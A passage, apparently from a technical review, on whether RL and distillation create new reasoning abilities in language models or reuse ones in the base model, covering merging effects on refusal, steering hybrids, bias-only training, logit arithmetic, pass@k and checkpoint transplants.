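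Other studies measure safety in merges without a long-reasoning model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges each of two instruct models with its pretrained base, varying λ from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, got worse as the base's share grew. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, stayed almost flat, at 60–62% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper argues that a merged model is inherently at least as safe as the base. But neither test measures refusal, and a merged model's outputs don't have to fall between those of the two models it combines.

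How much refusal survives also depends on the merging method. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged a safety specialist with four others, plain averaging never gave a refusal rate above 25% on HarmBench, while TIES reached 68.5% with their 4B models. Averaging five models reduces each update to a fifth of its strength, whereas TIES keeps each update's largest changes closer to full size. The starting model also matters. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that adding an ordinary mathematics update raised harmful compliance in a weakly safety-trained model but appeared to lower it in two stronger ones. The apparent drop was largely due to a scoring error.

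### Did the model lose its refusals or stop expressing them?

Suppose a reasoning model often complies with harmful requests, and mixing in an instruct model's weights makes it refuse again. The reasoning model may have kept its mechanism for refusing while something else suppressed it, or it may have lost the mechanism and regained it from the instruct model's weights. The mixing result alone doesn't show which happened.

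In a toy model, the tendency to refuse is a − b, where a is the strength of a refusal mechanism and b is the strength of whatever suppresses it.

| Model | a | b | Tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning model with refusal suppressed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning model with refusal lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway mix, refusal suppressed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway mix, refusal lost | 1 | 0 | 1 |

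In both cases the tendency is 2(1 − λ) at every mixing ratio. Even a perfectly measured interpolation curve would look the same.

Changing the behaviour without changing the weights is more informative. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to the hybrid Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes:

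| Model size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The same weights must therefore contain some safe behaviour that the thinking mode doesn't show. The effect is small, though, and the 8B difference could be due to chance. The result also doesn't establish that training suppressed refusals in the thinking mode, since that mode may have had less safety training to begin with.

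The OLMo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested include a likely case of the opposite kind. The pretrained 7B base gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. A version trained from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone did so on 35.1%, while the finished instruct model did so on 3.9%. The mathematics model had never been through the instruct model's safety training. If mixing the two brought the rate down, the instruct model would be the obvious source of the improvement. (The finished reasoning model, which had its own broader post-training, gave unsafe answers to 7.6%.)

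Adding safety by further training has the same ambiguity. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a small low-rank update can make reasoning models safer without reducing their reasoning performance. The update might reactivate an old refusal mechanism or create a new one.

Refusal can also return without the ability to judge how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to refuse harmful requests and the other to classify how harmful a request is. The merged models still refused 81–85% of adversarial requests, but their classification accuracy was at most 12.9%. This test may understate their ability to judge harm, because a model that refuses to classify a request gets no credit even if it detects the harm.

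Researchers could look for a suppressed mechanism directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses one to detect an intention to refuse inside reasoning models. If the probe found that signal in a reasoning model that then complied, suppression would be more likely, though a probe can also pick up information the model doesn't use.

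A better-controlled experiment would mix the same reasoning model, at the same ratios, with each of two instruct models that differ only in whether their training included refusals. If refusals returned only in the mixes with the refusal-trained model, they probably came from that model. If they returned in both sets of mixes, the reasoning model probably still had the mechanism for refusing.

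## Was the reasoning already in the base model?

Much of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning (RL) appears to add seems to be in the base model already. A base model with frozen weights can write most of an RL-trained model's reasoning if something else helps it decide when to backtrack, check a step or change approach. With the same help, it can write much less of a distilled model's reasoning. This fits the weight experiments, in which RL made small changes to the weights and distillation made large ones. But the help often comes from a trained reasoning model running alongside the base model, and it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning that trained model contributes.

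### A base model with borrowed timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a reasoning model's behaviour inside its base model. They first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. They found the categories with a sparse autoencoder, here a small network that describes each sentence's activations with a few recurring patterns, and used a language model to name the categories.

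They then trained one vector per category. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and looked for positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. At those positions, they added the category's vector to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through its layers, and adjusted the vector to make the reasoning model's token more likely. A small separate network set the vector's strength. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

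The hybrid runs the two models side by side on a new problem and outputs the next token when they agree on it. When they disagree, it uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category, adds the matching vector to the base model, and has the base model generate the token.

Three of the nine pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so their results are easy to compare.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base → hybrid | GSM8K: reasoning model | MATH-500: base → hybrid | MATH-500: reasoning model |
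|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5% → 95.5% | 97.2% | 61.1% → 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% → 78.4% | 97.6% | 61.0% → 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7% → 77.9% | 97.9% | 60.9% → 66.3% | 98.3% |

On these two tests and a further set of MATH problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%, with 0% at the two smallest sizes and almost 20% at the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

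The controls partly support this. In two RL pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced that to 20–28%, and random vectors of the same size made the base model worse. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the 32B model but widened it by 8% for the 1.5B model.

The hybrids steered only 5–12% of tokens for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this is too little information to dictate correct answers, but in principle it is enough. If a hybrid steers 50 tokens and picks one of 15 categories each time, the choices can carry 50 × log₂ 15, or about 195 bits, while an AIME answer takes only 10. Nothing in the training rewards encoding answers this way, so the base model probably doesn't receive the answer outright. It does receive more than timing, because a signal to backtrack just after an arithmetic slip also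 indicates that there was a slip, which the reasoning model may have detected.

The contrast between RL and distillation could also arise because RL-trained models stay closer to their base models. Any crude approximation should then reproduce them better, just as the rank-1 reconstructions by Cai and colleagues worked better the smaller the update was. The share of steered tokens can't fully explain the contrast, since the hybrids for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-14B steered similar shares (about 12% and 14%) but closed 68% and 19% of their gaps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training vectors might work badly for distilled models.

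The distilled models' scores may also be too high. The paper lists R1-Distill-1.5B at 93.4% on MATH-500 with at most 2,048 tokens per answer, while Yang and colleagues measured 86.0% for the 7B version. Inflated scores would make the recovery fractions too low. The absolute gains in the table aren't affected, and they still favour RL by a wide margin.

### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

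Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked at backtracking alone, in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. They gave both models the same chains of thought and recorded the activations at the tenth of 32 layers. For each model, they computed

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

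where "shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. This vector needs no training, so it can't contain anything that the researchers' optimisation put there.

The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength Ward and colleagues tried. They infer that distillation repurposed a representation the base model already had and connected it to a new behaviour.

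The vector does more than raise the probability of "wait". When projected onto the output vocabulary, the base model's version had no significant tendency to favour "wait" or "but". Vectors for other kinds of sentence, such as deduction steps, had much weaker effects on backtracking, although random noise also increased it somewhat.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They studied one model pair. The direction is active across most of the text, including where there is no backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. In the steering tests, they measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which would miss a base model reconsidering a step in other words.

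Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair with vectors trained specifically to work in the base model. Their hybrid closed none of the gap on GSM8K and 1.2% of it on MATH-500. So for this distilled model, two quite different methods indicate that the base model lacks something needed for long reasoning, even though it represents something that precedes backtracking.

### Training a bias and freezing everything else

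A vector can be trained to switch on reasoning in a base model without using a reasoning model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector at the end of each layer, the same for every token, and trained only those vectors with RL. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 131,000 parameters while the 8 billion original weights stayed frozen. The table compares this method with RL on all the weights, using training and test problems from the same data set.

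| Starting model | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: all weights | GSM8K: vectors | MATH: start | MATH: all weights | MATH: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

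The vectors gave at least 80% of the full gain in every case, but the starting scores near zero suggest that most of that gain did not come from better reasoning. The reward required the answer inside a particular LaTeX command, which a pretrained model is unlikely to use. Lin and colleagues measured 56.6% on GSM8K for the same Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt contained eight solved examples. Above that level, full training added 19.9 points and the vectors added 13.8, or 69% as much. This figure is rough because the two evaluations differ in other ways, but it is probably closer to the share of mathematical improvement that the vectors reproduced.

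A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found an even simpler source of improvement. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed over half of the gap to full RL training. It mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Starting the unmodified model's answers with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so this one word provided more than a third of the benefit of RL on this model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", with a smaller effect.

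They also moved vectors between related models, which resembles a weight transplant. Vectors trained on a pretrained model gave its instruct version 55% to 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors. Vectors trained on the instruct version gave the pretrained model only 28% to 38%, probably because an instruct model already answers in a usable form, so training its vectors didn't need to add that ability. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

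In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters with RL. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little space to describe a method for solving word problems, so nearly all the necessary machinery must have been in the frozen weights. This is stronger evidence than the random 1% selections of Adewuyi and colleagues, which still left millions of weights trainable. On harder tests such as the AIME, Morris and colleagues report keeping 90% of the improvement with 1,000 times fewer parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

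Small adapters can work for distillation as well. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes training a rank-1 adapter for every matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning written by R1. The adapters recovered 73–90% of the improvement from training all the weights. As with any rank-1 change, an adapter's effect depends on how strongly the input matches its learned pattern, so the adapter encodes both a behaviour and when to apply it. This result makes it less likely that distillation always needs complex new machinery. It might need many small detectors, which vectors without their own timing can't supply. The experiment started from an instruct model, though, and a pretrained model might need more.

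### Transferring reasoning through output probabilities

Some methods don't touch the large model's activations either. ThinkLogit, a method from Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, is a transplant in which the scores for the next token take the place of the weights:

score = L + α(S − S₀)

L is the large model's logit for a token, S and S₀ are the small model's logits after and before reasoning training, and α is the strength of the adjustment, normally 1. Suppose the large model's logits are 3 for "So" and 1 for "Wait", which gives "Wait" a 12% chance. If reasoning training lowered the small model's logit for "So" by 1 and raised its logit for "Wait" by 3, the combined logits are 2 and 4, and the chance of "Wait" rises to 88%.

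The main test combined Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the large model averaged 35.0%, the small one 33.1% and the combination 42.5%. The combination closed 30% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 45% of the gap to a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. The steered hybrids closed a similar share of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 12% to 32%, but on easier tests.

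Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with backtracking, checking and trying alternatives, and found that they were common in the combination's answers but almost absent from the large model's. Forcing the large model to continue by inserting "Wait" made its answers longer without the same gain in accuracy. The method also worked on Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models, raising MATH-500 scores by up to 25.9 points. Since these models share no ancestor with the small one, closeness in weight space can't explain the result.

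In tests on small models trained by RL, the four AIME scores rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, or four to seven more correct answers out of 240. These gains are too small to support a comparison with distillation.

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) used a more direct test in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. They let a base model write its answer, but replaced the tokens whose probability RL had reduced most with the RL-trained model's choices. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the RL-trained model on the 2024 AIME. Random replacements helped much less.

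These hybrids have the same weakness as the steered ones. A trained reasoning model reads the whole text and influences the important tokens. The base model writes the other 90%, but that is not very informative, because two competent models will agree on most tokens of a worked solution anyway.

### What new structure could mean

Deciding when to backtrack may be the hard part. To do it well, a model has to detect that a step looks wrong, estimate whether checking is worth the effort, and act on that estimate. If the base model can write a correction but never starts one at the right moment, training has added something more substantial than a preference. In the result from Ward and colleagues, for example, the base model had a signal that came before backtracking, but nothing connected that signal to the behaviour.

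RLVR may change the warning signals themselves very little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changed output probabilities but did not reshape the internal representations of arithmetic errors. To test how much of the timing is new, researchers could repeat the hybrid experiment with a classifier trained on the base model's activations. If the classifier chose moments and categories nearly as well as the reasoning model does, the base model would already have most of the information needed for timing too.

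Trained vectors raise a different problem, because they may create the abilities they are supposed to reveal. Sinii and colleagues base their interpretation on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. This is not generally true. For example, if a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when their sum exceeds 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are 1. Adding a constant 1 to the sum makes it fire when either input is 1, so the neuron computes a new function with the same weights.

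The same example shows why the size of an update doesn't settle the question. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that a first-order approximation around the base model, with no curvature term, describes RL-trained models well, and that internal representations drifted very little. In this approximation, training changes only how much each of the base model's existing features counts, which is close to pure reuse. Even so, reweighting old features can produce a procedure that the base model never carried out from start to finish, because small improvements compound over a long solution and can turn a procedure that almost always breaks down into one that usually finishes. Whether to call that procedure new is partly a matter of definition. The 26-byte update is therefore much stronger evidence against new components than against new combinations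 of existing ones.

### Does RL solve problems that the base model can't?

Pass@k can be used to test this without modifying either model. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up when both models get enough attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises the dispute. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k, which they took as a sign that RL reweights existing solutions. Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged RL keeps the trained model ahead.

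Recent results suggest that both patterns occur. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

Training can raise pass@1024 by reweighting strategies the base model already has, so a higher score doesn't by itself show new ability. Suppose a base model chooses a workable strategy once in 2,000 attempts, which gives it a pass@1024 of 40%. If training makes that strategy four times as common, pass@1024 rises to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They also prove that coverage can fall when training suppresses a strategy that some problems need.

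They then compared strategies directly, using 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL training, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's used binary search. This doesn't show that the base model couldn't use binary search there. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% means little without measuring how often that happens.

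A fall in pass@k is also ambiguous. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that for a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 256, this rate is about 198 when p is 0.1% and almost zero when p is 12.5%. RL usually samples about eight answers per problem, so one success suggests that p is around 12.5% and pass@256 is already near 100%. Most training therefore can't raise pass@256, but it can lower it on other problems by making answers less varied. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

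They offer two pieces of evidence that RL also extends what a model can solve. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance alone would produce some of these changes. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time. If it were tested twice on 100 such problems with no training in between, about 24 would seem to become solvable and another 24 would seem to become unsolvable.

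In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to explain by chance. But because these updates contain no correct solutions, they can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers the model could already write. The gain looks more like better exploration than a new mechanism.

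Much of the dispute may arise because benchmarks differ in how many problems the base model can already solve, and could therefore forget how to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the falls in pass@k to problems that the base model solved only occasionally and the trained model no longer solves. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced both rises and falls in pass@k in an image classifier first trained on data in which some digits were much more common than others. RL on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the classifier forgot the common ones. A classifier that started RL from random weights didn't lose coverage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models gain coverage on unfamiliar tasks, where there is little to forget, and lose it in mathematics, where forgetting hides the gains on hard problems.

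The Qwen Pilot Team found another sign that RL builds on rare behaviour. When they stopped Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling its least likely tokens during training (those outside the top 95% of probability), the trained model did substantially worse. RL seems to need those unlikely tokens, and the base model has to produce them at least occasionally.

Pass@k measures how often correct answers appear, and both reweighting and new mechanisms change that. Pass@k therefore can't distinguish between the two readings on its own, and neither can the early rise in pass@64 in the Qwen3 mixes.

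### One reasoning difference, many pretraining checkpoints

A more discriminating test would add the same reasoning difference to successive checkpoints from one pretraining run and see when it starts to work. If the difference relies on mechanisms learned in pretraining, it should fail on checkpoints that don't have them yet. Lin and colleagues came close when they added OLMo 2 7B's full post-training difference to three earlier checkpoints. These are the scores before and after.

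| Checkpoint | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 2.5% → 2.0% | 12.2% → 13.3% | 25.0% → 1.4% |
| End of stage 1 | 24.4% → 40.2% | 15.7% → 68.3% | 59.8% → 56.7% |
| Middle of stage 2 | 63.7% → 82.8% | 16.1% → 72.1% | 62.6% → 62.2% |
| Final (its own post-training) | 67.2% → 85.3% | 23.0% → 75.6% | 63.6% → 63.3% |

We can infer little about reasoning from the very early checkpoint. The transplant lowered its score on multiple-choice general knowledge questions from chance to almost zero, probably by stopping it from giving readable answers.

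At the end of stage 1, the transplant closed 88% of the gap to the finished model on IFEval but only 26% on GSM8K. A poor fit between the weight difference and this checkpoint should have hurt both skills, but instruction following transferred almost fully. The checkpoint therefore probably lacked mathematical ability, which stage 2 of pretraining supplied with its extra science and mathematics text. Another possible explanation is that instruction following tolerates a poor fit better.

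As with Tülu 3, comparing transplants from before and after the final RLVR stage gives a rough estimate of what that stage contributed. RLVR raised the GSM8K score by 2.8 points for the finished model and 2.9 for the stage 2 checkpoint, but lowered it by 0.2 for the checkpoint at the end of stage 1. These changes are small, but they are consistent with RL needing abilities that the stage 1 checkpoint lacks.

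Distance in weight space remains a rival explanation, as in the other OLMo 2 transplants by Lin and colleagues. One of those also shows that a transplant's immediate failure can be misleading. Adding a weight difference from early stage 1 ruined the final checkpoint, but after further fine-tuning the damaged checkpoint scored 78.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for the final checkpoint fine-tuned directly.

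A full version of the experiment would need a donor with long reasoning, trained by RL straight from a pretrained base. The mathematics-only version of OLMo 3 7B that Latif and colleagues tested is one candidate. A distilled model from the same base would allow a comparison between the two kinds of training. For each recipient, researchers would measure

- pass@k at large k before the transplant, with solved examples in the prompt so that format doesn't hide ability
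- the distance from the donor's starting checkpoint
- accuracy after the transplant on mathematics and on a comparison skill such as instruction following
- accuracy after a short round of fine-tuning that repairs the format without teaching mathematics.

An experiment could separate ability from distance by continuing to pretrain the donor's starting checkpoint on text without mathematics until it is as far from its original weights as one of the earlier checkpoints is. If it kept its mathematical ability, it and the earlier checkpoint would be equally distant recipients that differ mainly in ability. If the transplant worked only in the more able recipient, that would favour shared structure. If it worked in both, that would suggest that the weight difference carries a working mechanism. If it failed in both, the cause would probably be distance, and the steering hybrids, which don't move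 weights between models, would be the better way to compare the two checkpoints.
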